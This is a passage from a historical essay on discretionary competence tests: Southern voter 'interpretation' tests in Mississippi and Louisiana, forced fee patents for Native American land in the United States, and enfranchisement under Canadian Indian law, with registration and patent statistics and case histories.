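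The test itself came near the end of the form. The registrar chose a section of the state constitution, and the applicant copied it out, wrote an interpretation and added a statement about the duties of citizenship. Section 240 would have been an easy choice, because it is only nine words long and requires elections to be by ballot. Section 182, on tax exemptions for new businesses, runs to about 200 words in its 1961 version. The form gave no passing mark or model answer, so the registrar alone decided what was good enough. The law required everyone to take the test, but registrars often excused white applicants they considered "of good moral character". In 1960 the state also made good character a formal requirement, without defining it.

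*Southern Exposure* compares the answers from Issaquena County, in the Mississippi Delta. White applicants most often had to explain a short sentence saying that the voters of each district elected state senators every four years. One passed after writing only "equitable wrights". Another passed after writing that the government was for the people and by the people, which doesn't explain the sentence. Black applicants had to explain sections on alluvial land, the jurisdiction of equity courts and taxation. In 1964 all 640 eligible white residents were registered to vote, but only five of the 1,081 Black adults were.

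The six counties named in the federal lawsuit varied more. Amite County had one registered Black voter out of 2,560 Black adults, while Coahoma County had 1,371 out of 14,604, or about 9 percent. White registration in Coahoma was 96 percent. In Lowndes County, fewer than 1 percent of Black adults and only 36 percent of white adults were registered. The low white figure suggests that reasons unrelated to the test kept some people from registering.

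New state laws made the system harder to check. In 1960, the year Congress ordered registrars to preserve their records, Mississippi allowed its registrars to destroy theirs. In 1962 the legislature required applicants to complete the form without errors or assistance. It also barred registrars from telling applicants why they had failed, since that would count as assistance. Applicants who did not know what was wrong with an answer could hardly correct it or base an appeal on it. The legislature also had applicants' names published and let any qualified voter challenge an applicant.

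Cameron and one of the other two judges dismissed the lawsuit in 1964, holding that the government had no valid claim even if everything it alleged was true. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 1965. On the same day, it upheld the ruling against Louisiana's test in a case the government had already proved with evidence from registrars' offices.

### What Louisiana's registrars accepted

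Louisiana required the interpretation test in addition to a separate literacy test. An applicant could satisfy the literacy requirement by reading the preamble of the US Constitution to the registrar, or by writing it out in another language from dictation. Until 1960, the law also let people who could not read or write register if they could explain a section that the registrar read to them. In November 1962, the rolls still included 37,365 illiterate voters. Judge Wisdom concluded that the interpretation test had no rational connection with the ability to read and write.

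State officials sometimes said that the test measured something else. William Shaw, the lawyer for a legislative committee set up to preserve segregation, told registrars that it tested "native intelligence" rather than education, and that most white people had this intelligence and most Black people did not. But nobody can work out what a severance tax is, or how an appeal court gets its jurisdiction, through natural intelligence alone. The state constitution had 443 sections and filled 600 printed pages, and an untrained voter, however clever, could not have explained much of it.

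The grading was no better. One white applicant passed after interpreting a section as "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". A Black applicant had to explain a rule that let Louisiana tax railway rolling stock whose owners lived outside the state at up to forty mills, or four cents, per dollar of its value. The applicant wrote that if the owner did not live in the state, the tax could not exceed forty mills on the dollar. The registrar rejected this answer, which left out some details, such as which authority assessed the property, but captured the main point.

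Registrars also rejected a Black applicant who wrote that the right to assemble let people join any lawful group they chose. They rejected another who explained that officials needed a warrant to search a house and that it had to specify what they were looking for. One applicant recalled a registrar saying that the answer was right but not worded the way she wanted. In East Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, eight Black schoolteachers failed and eight illiterate white people passed.

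White applicants often had help. Some admitted that they had seen cards with sample answers, and one signed the sample card by mistake. In one parish, nearly every applicant's wording changed when the registrar changed the wording of the approved answer. This is stronger evidence of coaching than any single admission, because applicants working independently would not all change their phrasing at once.

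The government's lawyers chose the examples, and most registrars gave the test orally and left no written answers. A fairer comparison would have someone else grade every surviving answer to the same section without knowing the applicants' race. A misspelled phrase is plainly a worse answer than an accurate summary of the tax rule, but blind grading would show how often registrars graded unfairly. The court relied on a large body of such cases, with especially full records from seven parishes, and found a consistent pattern rather than a few bad officials.

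### One law in twenty-one parishes

Louisiana's constitution included the test from 1921, but registrars rarely, if ever, used it before the mid-1950s. They did not need it, because Black people had little reason to register. The Democratic Party allowed only white people to vote in its primaries, and whoever won the primary won the election. When the Supreme Court banned white primaries in 1944, Louisiana had 1,029 Black voters. By 1952 it had about 120,000, and by 1956 it had 161,410. The wording of the test had barely changed, so the growth shows that a test written into law has little effect if officials don't apply it.

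Segregationists then revived the interpretation test. In 1956 the Citizens' Councils published a manual that urged members to remove supposedly unqualified voters and told registrars to enforce the test. In Ouachita Parish the local council challenged all 5,782 Black voters, and officials struck off all but 595. One complaint was that these voters had never passed the test, although the registrar had not been giving it when they registered. They now had to pass it to get back on the rolls. White voters had registered under the same procedures, but the councils did not challenge most of them.

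The government proved that 21 of the state's 64 parishes used the test. The table gives the figures for six of them and the total for all 21.

| Parish | White adults, 1960 | White voters, December 1960 | Black adults, 1960 | Black voters, March 1956 | Black voters, December 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bienville | 5,617 | 5,175 | 4,077 | 587 | 25 |
| East Feliciana | 4,200 | 2,448 | 4,102 | 1,361 | 82 |
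| Ouachita | 40,185 | 24,789 | 16,377 | 5,782 | 729 |
| Rapides | 44,823 | 30,362 | 18,141 | 3,160 | 3,073 |
| Red River | 3,294 | 3,429 | 2,181 | 1,512 | 27 |
| St. Helena | 2,363 | 2,478 | 2,082 | 1,694 | 1,243 |
| All 21 parishes | 212,273 | 162,427 | 107,446 | 25,361 | 10,256 |

Across the 21 parishes, Black registration fell by 60 percent in under five years, while white registration rose slightly. Red River and St. Helena had more white voters on their rolls than white adults in the census. Old entries for people who had died or moved may explain the excess. Most white voters had registered before the test came into use, so their registration reflects an exemption in practice rather than knowledge of constitutional law.

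Elsewhere in Louisiana, the number of Black voters rose. The statewide total fell by only 2,377 between 1956 and 1960, according to a state committee that boasted about the results. The 21 parishes lost about 15,000, so the rest of the state must have gained more than 12,000.

Among the 21 parishes, all under the same constitution, Red River lost 98 percent of its Black voters and Rapides lost 3 percent. Differences in schooling could not have produced that gap in less than five years. Purges, local politics and registrars' choices are much more likely causes, though the table does not show how much each contributed.

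Low registration also had other causes. Judge Wisdom quoted the political scientists Donald Matthews and James Prothro, who thought poverty and poor schooling reduced Black Southerners' motivation to register and strengthened white resistance. Wisdom replied that nobody could have blamed apathy in 1897, when, he wrote, Black registration had equalled white. It was about a fifth lower that year, but the two had been almost equal in 1888, so his point stands. Poverty may have kept some people from ever registering, but it can't explain why thousands of registered voters disappeared from the rolls.

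### Separating the test from poll taxes and violence

The effect of literacy tests on the original disenfranchisement is harder to isolate, because Southern states usually introduced them alongside other barriers, after years of violence. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that the new laws mostly confirmed an exclusion that white Southerners had already achieved by other means.

Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, tested this by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. These counties had similar farms, labour markets and racial attitudes, but their states adopted voting restrictions at different times. If turnout fell in one county after its state passed a law but not across the border, the law was probably responsible. Naidu estimated that poll taxes and literacy tests each reduced overall turnout by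 8 to 22 percent and raised the Democratic share of the vote by 1 to 7 percent. Violence that affected both sides of a border equally would not distort these estimates, but a campaign of intimidation that began with the law and stopped at the state line could.

The study also found that disenfranchisement reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 percent, with no significant change in white schools. This supports Du Bois's view that political power leads to education. So states that excluded Black voters for lack of schooling then provided less schooling to Black children. The finding covers the voting restrictions as a whole, so it doesn't show the effect of literacy tests alone.

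Gray and Jenkins (2024), in *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970*, compared presidential and gubernatorial election results in all fifty states as states adopted and dropped each restriction. They found that the poll tax accounted for most of the disenfranchisement in the South, where it could keep nearly a quarter of the electorate from voting. The evidence that literacy tests reduced voting was weaker. They suggest that the tests may mainly have excluded uneducated white people, because poll taxes and other laws had already removed so many Black voters.

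This seriously challenges the idea that literacy tests were the main tool of exclusion in every period. But a test can have little effect on turnout and still be unfair. If a poll tax has already kept a Black farmer from voting, his absence adds nothing to the measured effect of the literacy test, even if the registrar would have failed him. State totals also do not show which voters were Black.

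The effect of the understanding clause is easier to isolate in Louisiana in the 1950s. The state had abolished its poll tax in 1934 and lost its white primary in 1944, so neither could have caused the later fall in registration. Keele, Cubbison and White (*Suppressing Black Votes*, 2021) assembled registration records by race from the end of Reconstruction onward and examined the parishes that used the clause. Black registration there fell by nearly 30 percentage points, and the clause had little effect on white registration.

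The court's table shows a smaller drop, from about 24 to 10 percent of Black adults between 1956 and 1960, using the 1960 population for both years. The two figures may cover different dates or make different comparisons. Either way, the parishes that used the test were often the ones where Citizens' Councils purged the rolls, so some of the loss came from the purges. The test then kept purged voters from registering again.

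Registration and turnout rose after Congress suspended literacy tests across most of the South in 1965. In Mississippi, only 6.7 percent of Black adults were registered in 1964. *Southern Exposure* reports that total Black registration grew from about 2.2 million that year to 4.3 million in 1980. Gray and Jenkins put Southern turnout in presidential elections at 41 percent in 1960 and just over 51 percent in 1968. These increases were not all due to the suspension, because the poll tax ended at about the same time, the federal government enforced voting rights more firmly and the population grew. The growth in Louisiana's Black registration between 1944 and 1956, while the test was still law, is clearer evidence that many Black people would register when officials let them.

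### What discretion let registrars do

A Louisiana registrar decided whether to give the test, which constitutional section to use, whether to help and whether the answer was reasonable. Any one of these powers was enough to fail someone. Even a registrar who graded every answer honestly could ask one applicant to interpret a section on freedom of speech and another to interpret one on the bond issue for New Orleans sewers.

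Simpler tests gave officials fewer ways to discriminate, but officials still found some. North Carolina required only reading and writing, "to the satisfaction of the registrar". In 1940 the political scientist Ralph Bunche described a Black schoolteacher who read the required section and then had to define terms in it. When the teacher objected that the law did not require definitions, the registrar replied, "You must satisfy me." Virginia asked for fifteen pieces of information in the applicant's own handwriting. White applicants usually got a form listing the questions, while Black applicants often got an almost blank sheet of ruled paper. In Alabama, the dean of education at the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college, waited three days to submit his application, and the board never answered it.

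Honest registrars also faced political pressure. The 1921 convention had let a board controlled by Louisiana's top elected officials dismiss almost any registrar at will. In 1958 and 1959, that board and the legislature's segregation committee held mandatory meetings for registrars and handed out the Citizens' Councils' manual. Mary Flournoy, a former registrar in Winn Parish, testified that the committee's chairman told her to use the hard cards on Black applicants if she could not fail them any other way. Such instructions did not have the same effect everywhere, as Winn lost about a quarter of its Black voters by 1960, far less than Red River.

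Wisdom thought that even a registrar who tried to be fair would have had trouble judging a vague answer objectively, because registrars had grown up under segregation and had to live among neighbours who supported it. With no written standard, an examiner might read one applicant's mistake as ignorance and another's as nerves without noticing.

Judge West, who dissented, thought the court should have banned the abuses and left the test alone. A federal appeals court had taken a similar view in 1933, when it described the clause as an intelligence test that applied to all races and noted that a rejected applicant could take the case to a jury. This argument works if a judge can tell whether a registrar's decision was correct. A court can order a registrar to accept anyone who reads a given sentence aloud, but an order to accept every "reasonable" interpretation of any of 443 sections is much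 harder to enforce, especially when nobody writes down the spoken answer.

In 1962 Louisiana introduced a citizenship test in which applicants drew one of ten cards and had to answer four of six clear multiple-choice questions correctly. This removed most of the registrar's control over questions and grading. The court still blocked the test in the 21 parishes for people who had been old enough to vote there before it began, until everyone had registered again or the effects of past discrimination had gone. Most white voters had already registered under easier rules, so even a perfectly graded test would have mainly burdened the Black people whom registrars had kept out.

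Discretion can also work in an applicant's favor. In Mozambique a notary's leniency helped Musi Chambeni get his certificate, perhaps because officials wanted a wealthy man as an example. Officials in both Mozambique and the American South could use a loose rule to pass the people they wanted and reject others. Thomas Kernan, a delegate to Louisiana's 1898 convention, wanted to end Black voting but opposed the understanding clause because it let a registrar give or deny the vote "at his own sweet will". He thought it unsafe to trust any ordinary person with that much power.

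## Whose interests did a finding of competence serve? Native American land in the United States

Federal officials judged whether Native landholders were "competent and capable" of managing their own affairs, a standard as vague as the one Louisiana's registrars used mainly to fail people. The federal officials, however, did most of their harm by passing people. McMillen counts more than 32,000 fee patents between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres, and estimates that about 10,000 of them went to people who had not consented. A later commissioner gave the same figure for 1917 to early 1920 alone, so the number issued without consent over the whole period may be higher.

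### What a finding of competence changed

The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior end the twenty-five-year trust on an allotment early by issuing a fee patent, which made the land taxable and let the owner sell it. Under the Indian Office's *Rules and Regulations Relating to the Issuance of Patents in Fee* (1910), a landholder applied to the superintendent, the federal official in charge of the reservation. The superintendent posted public notices for thirty days and then sent the application to Washington with a detailed report on the applicant's competence.

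The certificate of competency that Congress created in 1910 involved the same kind of report, but it was for people who already held a fee patent that restricted sale. Congress allowed certificates only "upon application", but the Burke Act did not mention an application, and officials later relied on that omission.

Landholders could sell land without either document. A landholder whom officials considered incompetent could ask them to arrange a sale, and they allowed it if it seemed to be in the owner's interest. The superintendent valued the land, advertised it for sixty days and took sealed bids, but could not consider any below the valuation. Indian Service employees could not bid or help a bidder.

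Once an owner had an unrestricted fee patent, none of these safeguards applied, and the county could sell the land if the owner did not pay the tax.

### Four approval rates under one law

In the year to June 1908, the Indian Office approved 1,787 applications for fee patents and denied 68. A year later, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs reported 1,166 approvals and 836 denials. By these figures, the approval rate fell from 96 to 58 percent. But the second report lists only 1,934 applications received, 68 fewer than the approvals and denials combined. The 836 may therefore include the 68 earlier denials, in which case the approval rate for the second year was 60 percent.

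The candidates can't have changed that much in a year. About as many people applied as before, and the law still required them to be "competent and capable". But the office now wanted more evidence. In 1907 and 1908 it had accepted the superintendent's word that an applicant was competent. From 1909 the superintendent had to answer 33 questions, including how the applicant had managed in the past and planned to use the land. The commissioner explained that speculators had been pressing landholders to apply and then cheating them out of much of the land's value.

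The Commissioner of Indian Affairs later claimed that the stricter test had worked. The share of new owners who failed "to make good" fell from 60 percent in 1907 and 1908 to about 30 percent between 1909 and 1912. In the later period, the office approved about 3,400 applications and denied about 2,000.

Better selection can't explain the whole improvement if the later applicants were like the earlier ones. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants would have lost their land. The office was approving about 63 of every 100, so even an examiner who never made a mistake would have had to approve the 40 who would have kept their land and 23 who would have lost it. About 37 percent of the new owners would still have lost their land. Losses may also have fallen because most approved applications by then covered only part of a person's land, and because the newest owners had not had much time to lose theirs.

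The office later became more generous again, as the commissioners' figures show.

| Year to June | Approved | Denied | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 1,787 | 68 | 96% |
| 1909 | 1,166 | 836 | 58% |
| About 1913 | 520 | 259 | 67% |
| 1917 | 2,203 | 297 | 88% |

Some of the rise after 1913 may reflect stronger applicants, but it also came after Franklin Lane became Secretary of the Interior and Cato Sells became commissioner. Both wanted to release people quickly. An applicant's chances depended heavily on who ran the department that year.

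### Who examined, and who gained

The first competency commission began work in 1909 on the Omaha reservation in Nebraska, where the original trust period was about to end. It sorted landholders into those who were fully competent, those who could handle some business but should not own their land outright, and those who needed continued supervision. McMillen writes that the commissioners sympathized with white neighbours who wanted the land. They released people from the trust who had not applied, who had protested or who spoke no English. He writes that the Omaha lost 95 percent of their land, but does not say over how many years. Bristow notes in *The Dawes Act* (2025) that non-members owned most of the reservation by the 1930s.

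Lane revived the commissions in 1915. Members went through a list of a reservation's residents, questioned people and were supposed to visit their homes. They judged people mainly on literacy and the ability to support themselves. According to *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913–1920*, one commissioner, John Wise, heard an ordinary case in fifteen to thirty minutes and required no education. The office kept no record of what happened to people after he passed them, so he didn't know and couldn't learn from his mistakes.

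Other examiners were more cautious. O. M. McPherson, who led a commission to the Kiowa agency in Oklahoma, found that only twelve of the five hundred people he interviewed would sign an application. He advised Lane to wait nine or ten years before trying again.

By the end of 1917, superintendents had been responsible for 13,545 fee patents, compared with 1,824 for the commissions, and nobody supervised the superintendents closely. At the Otoe agency in Oklahoma, the superintendent and his clerk worked with a local land dealer to get about two dozen people to apply. They filled in the forms, vouched for the applicants' competence and charged them for the service.

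Honest officials also had reasons to find landholders competent. In his 1917 declaration of policy, Commissioner of Indian Affairs Cato Sells listed "reduced appropriations" by the federal government among the benefits of releasing them from supervision. Counties gained taxpayers, and white buyers gained a chance to acquire the land. Burton French, a congressman from Idaho, gave Sells a list of Coeur d'Alene people he considered competent. Officials who wanted to protect their jobs had the opposite interest, but landholders bore most of the harm from a mistake in either direction.

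### Applying, refusing and hiring a lawyer

Officials also disagreed about what counted as evidence of competence. In September 1906 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, Francis Leupp, told his staff that if an applicant hired a lawyer or agent, they should treat this as "presumptive proof" of incompetence. He reasoned that the procedure was free and that a prudent person would not pay for unnecessary help. The rule may have discouraged people who charged applicants for needless services, but it also counted against applicants who wanted independent advice before taking on taxes and debt.

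In 1912 the agent at Crow Creek in South Dakota thought that merely asking for a fee patent was evidence of incompetence, because an owner could use the land in the same way under a trust patent without paying tax. In 1917 Morton Colgrove, the superintendent on the Coeur d'Alene reservation in Idaho, reported that many people had refused their patents because the government had promised them twenty-five years without tax. He took their refusal as a sign of competence.

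The Crow Creek agent and Colgrove both recognized that a sensible landholder might prefer to keep the trust. The agent concluded that people who wanted a fee patent should not have one, while Colgrove thought that people who refused one were ready for it. An examiner who followed both would have issued patents only to people who wanted to stay under the trust.

Lane came close to making this his policy. He told McPherson to submit the names of competent people who had not applied, because they were "the very ones we should be sure to get". Two of them, Leo Sampson and Allen Patawa, lived on the Umatilla reservation in Oregon. Sampson was a government interpreter, and the commission called him "well educated, industrious and frugal". Patawa had one of the best farms on the reservation. Both begged Lane to leave their land in trust. Patawa said he might be tempted to sell and would then lose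 both the land and the money. Sampson expected white neighbours to try to take his land. Lane replied that the commission had found them competent and declined to intervene.

Sampson also told Lane that other people at Umatilla had seen what was happening to the two men and decided it was better to remain incompetent. Officials had hoped that successful candidates like these two would inspire their neighbours.

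The "last arrow" ceremonies, at which a new citizen put down his bow and took up a plough, depended on willing candidates. When Lane learned that people at Umatilla opposed the patents, he cancelled the ceremony planned there. He told the superintendent to hand over the patents in person, send them by registered mail to anyone who refused, and notify the tax collector.

Some forced patents went to people who did not meet the standard. Rush Roberts, president of the Pawnee Tribal Council, told a commission through an interpreter that he could not read, write or speak English and did not want a patent. The commission issued him one anyway. Few Pawnees still had their land after the commission finished its work.

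### Ancestry in place of evidence

In June 1906 Congress removed the restrictions on land belonging to every adult of mixed ancestry on the White Earth reservation in Minnesota. Leupp, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, had opposed the law because he thought that dividing citizens by blood was contrary to the spirit of the Constitution, and he knew that many of these people could not yet manage alone. Within a month, a Minneapolis newspaper reported that speculators had got landholders drunk and that 250 mortgages had been filed in one town. The local agent knew of no case in which anyone had used drink to obtain a signature, but he confirmed that many people had already sold or mortgaged their land.

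Eleven years later, Sells made a similar rule for the whole country. In April 1917 he promised full control of their property to all able-bodied adults with less than half Native ancestry. People with half or more would still have to be investigated first. Graduates of government schools could also qualify at twenty-one if they had "demonstrated competency". In March 1919 Sells extended the faster route to people with exactly half Native ancestry. In his 1917 report as Commissioner of Indian Affairs, he admitted that ancestry had not been a criterion before and was not always "a safe standard".

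Officials could defend the rule by pointing out that, around 1913, 90 percent of new fee patents went to people with half or less Native ancestry. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs attributed this to inherited ability and to homes that were "somewhat more advanced", but conceded that mixed ancestry did not prove competence. Examiners who believed his explanation would have been more willing to approve such people, so the figure is weak evidence that those approved were more competent than others. If home life and knowledge of English made the difference, officials could have asked about those directly.

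For people below the line, this was hardly a merit test any more. An official who examined someone could at least discover that they couldn't read a contract, but under this rule officials presumed competence based on who a person's grandparents were. The rule was also much quicker to apply, and from 1917 to 1920 the office issued more than 17,000 fee patents. The agent at Round Valley in California expected so much anger that he kept the plan secret from the people it affected.

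### Could releasing people have helped them?

The officials' case was strongest on credit. Farming depends on borrowing, and Bristow notes that Native farmers could not get bank loans without title to their land, even if they understood how credit worked. Thousands of people applied for fee patents, some no doubt for good reasons. By McMillen's figures, roughly two thirds of the patents do not count as forced. Sells also allowed officials to hold back part of a person's land as a home. White landowners could not opt out of property tax, so Lane thought competent Native landowners should not be able to either.

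But the tax exemption was more than a favour. In 1931 the Nez Perce business committee and advisory council described the protection of the trust as a property right. Their people had given up land, independence and a way of life partly in exchange for it, whereas white farmers who owed property tax had made no such bargain.

Releasing people also put their land at risk, even if they were competent. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, said in 1928 that she had not wanted her fee patent but believed she had to take it. Her family had no money for the taxes and owed other debts, so they had to sell the land. Other owners mortgaged their land to pay the tax and lost it when they could not repay the loan. At the Kiowa agency, overdue taxes carried interest of 18 percent a year. Someone could farm well and still not have enough cash when the bill arrived, so a sale was poor evidence that the owner had been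 incompetent.

Lane's policy was also inconsistent. If Sampson could manage his own affairs, he could decide whether to keep his land in trust. If officials thought he could not judge his own interests, they might have had grounds to overrule him, but then they should not have released him.

Lane and Sells had expected even people who lost their land to end up better off, but the office did not track these people long enough to find out. Reports of people selling their land and spending the money alarmed Lane's successor, John Barton Payne. He began rejecting many of the commissions' recommendations, often released only part of an owner's land, and abolished the commissions in November 1920. He left the superintendents in charge but told them to be very cautious and to require proof of competence regardless of ancestry.

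### The Coeur d'Alene refusal

Morris Antelope, Anasta Smo and Philip Wildshoe were among the Coeur d'Alene people who received fee patents after a commission visited in 1916. None of them had applied, and all three refused to accept the patents or pay tax. Such objections counted for little. In his list of further candidates the following year, Colgrove wrote that one person would "strenuously oppose" a patent but should have it anyway.

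In June 1920 Antelope, Smo and others spent an afternoon arguing with the new superintendent, H. D. Lawshe. Antelope said that the land was still in trust because its owners had never agreed to the change, so the taxes were illegal. He also objected that nobody had consulted the tribe. Lawshe answered that competence was an individual matter, and that even a council of every Native person in the country could not change the law. He assumed that somebody else had given Antelope these ideas.

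Wildshoe hired a lawyer, who demanded that the government cancel the patent. In December 1920 the Interior Department's chief lawyer, Charles Mahaffie, agreed that officials had no authority to issue patents to people who refused them. The department cancelled these patents in January 1921, but the counties still claimed tax for 1918 to 1920. The federal government sued them on behalf of Antelope and Smo and lost in the district court.

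Some lawyers in the Justice Department did not want to appeal. One of them, an assistant attorney general named Underwood, warned that requiring consent would "subject the Interior Department to the will of the Indian". The Interior Department pressed for an appeal anyway.

The federal appeals court ruled for the landholders in *United States v. Benewah County* (1923). The district court had relied on an older case in which a settler became the owner of public land before he received the patent. The appeals court pointed out that the settler had applied for the land and repeatedly demanded his patent, whereas these landholders had never applied and had refused theirs.

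The court also treated restrictions on sale differently from the tax exemption. Congress could lift the restrictions with or without the owner's consent. But the government's promise of twenty-five years without tax had become a property right, which it could not withdraw without the owner's consent. The judges therefore read the Burke Act as allowing an early fee patent only if the landholder applied or consented.

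The ruling came too late for the men who had started the dispute. McMillen writes that Antelope, Smo and Wildshoe all lost their land because they had refused to pay the taxes.

### What counted as consent

Charles Burke, who had drafted the 1906 Act as a congressman, was Commissioner of Indian Affairs when the court ruled. He said the decision matched what he had always intended. But the landholders in the case had openly refused their patents, and most others had not. Burke decided that accepting a patent had the same effect as applying for one. He also treated mortgaging or selling the land as acceptance, even if the owner had never held the patent document.

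This rule penalized people for following official advice. On the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota, the office had issued 682 patents without application or consent. Staff told William Larvie to accept his and keep up with the taxes. When he later asked the office to cancel it, he was told to prove that he had protested. He succeeded after three years. Others had received patents while fighting in the First World War or away at boarding school, and some did not know that their land had become taxable until the county sold it.

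Congress passed laws in 1927 and 1931 that let the government cancel forced patents. Each owner had to apply and show that they had not asked for the patent or had protested against it. The 1927 law excluded anyone who had sold or mortgaged the land. The 1931 law helped people who had sold only part of it, but neither law helped those who had lost all of it. The government cancelled about 470 patents under the two laws, fewer than 5 percent of the estimated 10,000.

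Government lawyers gradually abandoned Burke's view during the 1930s. One argued that a person who pays tax to avoid losing their land is acting under compulsion. Another wrote that real consent required "the conscious surrender of a known right". By that standard, a signature on a receipt proved very little, since many people had signed because officials advised them to, or because neighbours told them they would otherwise lose their land.

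Burke's rule protected buyers who had paid for land in good faith, but the government could have compensated the former owners without taking land from anyone. In 1934 the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache tribal council asked the government to survey what people had lost and pay them from federal funds. John Collier, the new commissioner, replied that many other reservations had suffered similar losses and that paying for them all would cost a great deal.

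## Was the new status wanted? Enfranchisement under Canadian Indian law

Morris Antelope and his neighbours had to fight a status that officials had already given them. In Canada, a man who did not want enfranchisement could at first choose not to apply, so the number of applications gives some idea of how many people thought the exchange was worthwhile. The Canadian Encyclopedia says that only one person was voluntarily enfranchised under the 1857 Act. Later governments improved the terms and also began to enfranchise people without asking them.

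### The terms of 1857

The entry requirements were hard to meet for people who had few schools. Men who could not read could enter a three-year probation only if they were forty or younger, and the commissioners had to approve them both before and after it. Every candidate also had to choose a surname that the commissioners accepted, which became his legal name.

A man who passed got a rather poor form of property. The Province of Canada gave him his plot of reserve land only for his lifetime, and he owed municipal and school taxes on it. His children could inherit it outright. If he left no descendants, his widow could stay until she died or remarried, and then the land went to the Crown instead of returning to the tribe.

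An enfranchised man's family stayed under supervision even though he had passed a test of independence. The government kept the capital of his wife's and children's shares of tribal money in trust and paid his wife only the interest. If he died while a child was under twenty-one, the superintendent general of Indian affairs became guardian of the child's property, even if the mother was alive. The widow could live on the family's land as long as the superintendent general thought she lived "respectably".

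The tribe also lost property, because each successful candidate took a piece of the reserve and a share of the tribe's capital with him. If the land passed to a creditor, the creditor could live there even if he was not Native. A council therefore had good reason to object to an enfranchisement even if it thought the candidate was capable of running his own life.

### Easier terms and the first compulsion

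In 1869 the Parliament of the new Dominion of Canada replaced the reading test with a vaguer one, under which a man had to seem "a safe and suitable person" to own land, judging by his degree of civilization and his reputation for integrity and sobriety. If an enfranchised man died childless, the Crown now had to hold his land for the benefit of his people. But he still owned it only for life, and some Native people objected to the Act partly for this reason.

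The same Act interfered with how Native nations governed themselves. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Gradual Enfranchisement Act*, adult men were to elect chiefs for three-year terms, and a chief could lose office for "dishonesty, intemperance, or immorality". Nobody could live on a reserve without the superintendent general's permission. Councils suspicious of enfranchisement could see that it came with outside control over their leaders and land.

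A woman with Indian status now lost it if she married a man without it, as did the children of the marriage, and this rule lasted until 1985. She received no land in exchange. According to *A Treatise on the Six-Nation Indians*, a woman who married a white man got ten years of her annuity in a single payment and nothing afterwards, and her children had no claim.

A man had to prove his sobriety to a commissioner before he could give up his Indian status, but a woman lost hers without any examination because of whom she married. It is hard to see how marrying could show readiness for citizenship, so this rule fits the government's aim of reducing the number of people with Indian status much better than its aim of rewarding the deserving.

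The Indian Act of 1876 added three more routes to enfranchisement. Kirkby (2020) explains in *Paradises Lost?* that a band (the legal unit into which the government organized Native people) could now vote to let its members apply. Unmarried women could apply for themselves. University graduates, doctors, lawyers and priests were enfranchised automatically, because legislators assumed that these men wanted enfranchisement and that their councils were stopping them. A council could block an application by refusing to allot the man any reserve land.

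Prime Minister John A. Macdonald, who was also superintendent general, complained in 1882 that there was still no "much-to-be-desired demand for enfranchisement". Two years later his government took away the councils' veto, so the Governor-General could order an allotment of reserve land once an applicant had completed a three-year probation. The terms were much better than those of 1857. The owner would hold the land outright, though he still needed permission to sell it, and would pay no tax on it until the government decided otherwise.

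Macdonald then made enfranchisement less necessary. His Electoral Franchise Act gave the federal vote to Native men in the older provinces, whom his officials considered "civilized", and let them keep their legal status. That right lasted only from 1886 to 1898, according to Kirkby's *Reconstituting Canada* (2019). But it showed that a man could vote in Canadian elections and still belong to his band.

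### Who took the offer before 1900

Kirkby searched the archives for every enfranchisement between 1857 and 1900 and found 57, along with 25 applications that failed.

| Band | Enfranchised | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wyandots of Anderdon, Ontario | 36 | 0 |
| Sarnia and Alnwick bands, Ontario | 16 | 1 |
| Moravians of the Thames, Ontario | 3 | 1 |
| Six Nations of Grand River, Ontario | 1 | 6 |
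| Four other Ontario bands | 0 | 9 |
| St. Peter's, Manitoba | 1 | 0 |
| Two British Columbia bands | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 57 | 25 |

The encyclopedia's figure of one can still be right, since this count includes people who left under the later Acts. The total also makes the process look easier than it was. Besides the Wyandots, twenty people in Ontario were enfranchised, but Kirkby says that only eleven had applied and the rest were family members. With the one man in Manitoba, that makes twelve successful applicants and 25 recorded failures, so about one in three recorded applicants succeeded. Other failures probably went unrecorded.

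### Failure to qualify, or refusal?

Lack of schooling must explain some of this. A commission of inquiry in 1858 was surprised to find that the government's efforts to "civilize" Native people were still piecemeal after almost thirty years, and the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Gradual Civilization Act (1857)* adds that the Indian Department lacked money and organization. Men the government had hardly taught could not be expected to read and write English well. Those who knew they would fail had no reason to apply, so the test itself could explain even a shortage of applications.

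Others had no chance to become enfranchised. Officials divided Native nations into "civilized" bands in the older provinces and "uncivilized" ones in the west, and until 1888 nobody in the west could apply. James Settee, an Anglican missionary in Manitoba, had his first application turned down for this reason, although the department considered him "in every way qualified". He succeeded after the government extended the rules to Manitoba in 1895.

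But schooling does not easily explain the differences between bands. The Wyandots numbered only about ninety people, yet they account for nearly two thirds of all the enfranchisements. They were refugees from the Wendat Confederacy, which earlier wars had scattered, and most chose to give up their separate status together. The Moravians of the Thames, another small refugee community, let a few members enfranchise but set their own conditions to protect the community's future.

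By contrast, few members of the Six Nations, also called the Haudenosaunee, sought enfranchisement. Officials ranked the Six Nations among the most "civilized" peoples in the country, so they should have supplied many candidates if readiness had determined the numbers. Kirkby found seven candidates over a period of more than forty years, of whom one succeeded. One of the seven, the physician Oronhyatekha, can hardly have lacked education. Kirkby argues that the Six Nations and other peoples had their own laws about who belonged to them, and that they defeated enfranchisement by enforcing those laws against both their own members and the government.

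This makes "refusal" ambiguous. A man might not have wanted enfranchisement, or he might have wanted it but his council would not give up the land. Councils lost their veto in 1884, which helps to separate the two explanations. If councils had been holding back many willing men, applications should have surged after that. Yet only eleven applicants outside the Wyandot band succeeded in Ontario in the whole period to 1900, which is fewer than one a year even if all of them came after 1884.

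A man could still have stayed away because he feared what his relatives and neighbours would think. That pressure was real, but it differs from failing an examination, and their good opinion was part of what he would have given up. The early numbers therefore support refusal as the main reason men stayed away in the communities that officials thought most qualified. They are weak evidence about poorer bands with few schools and about the west.

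### Enfranchisement by the thousand

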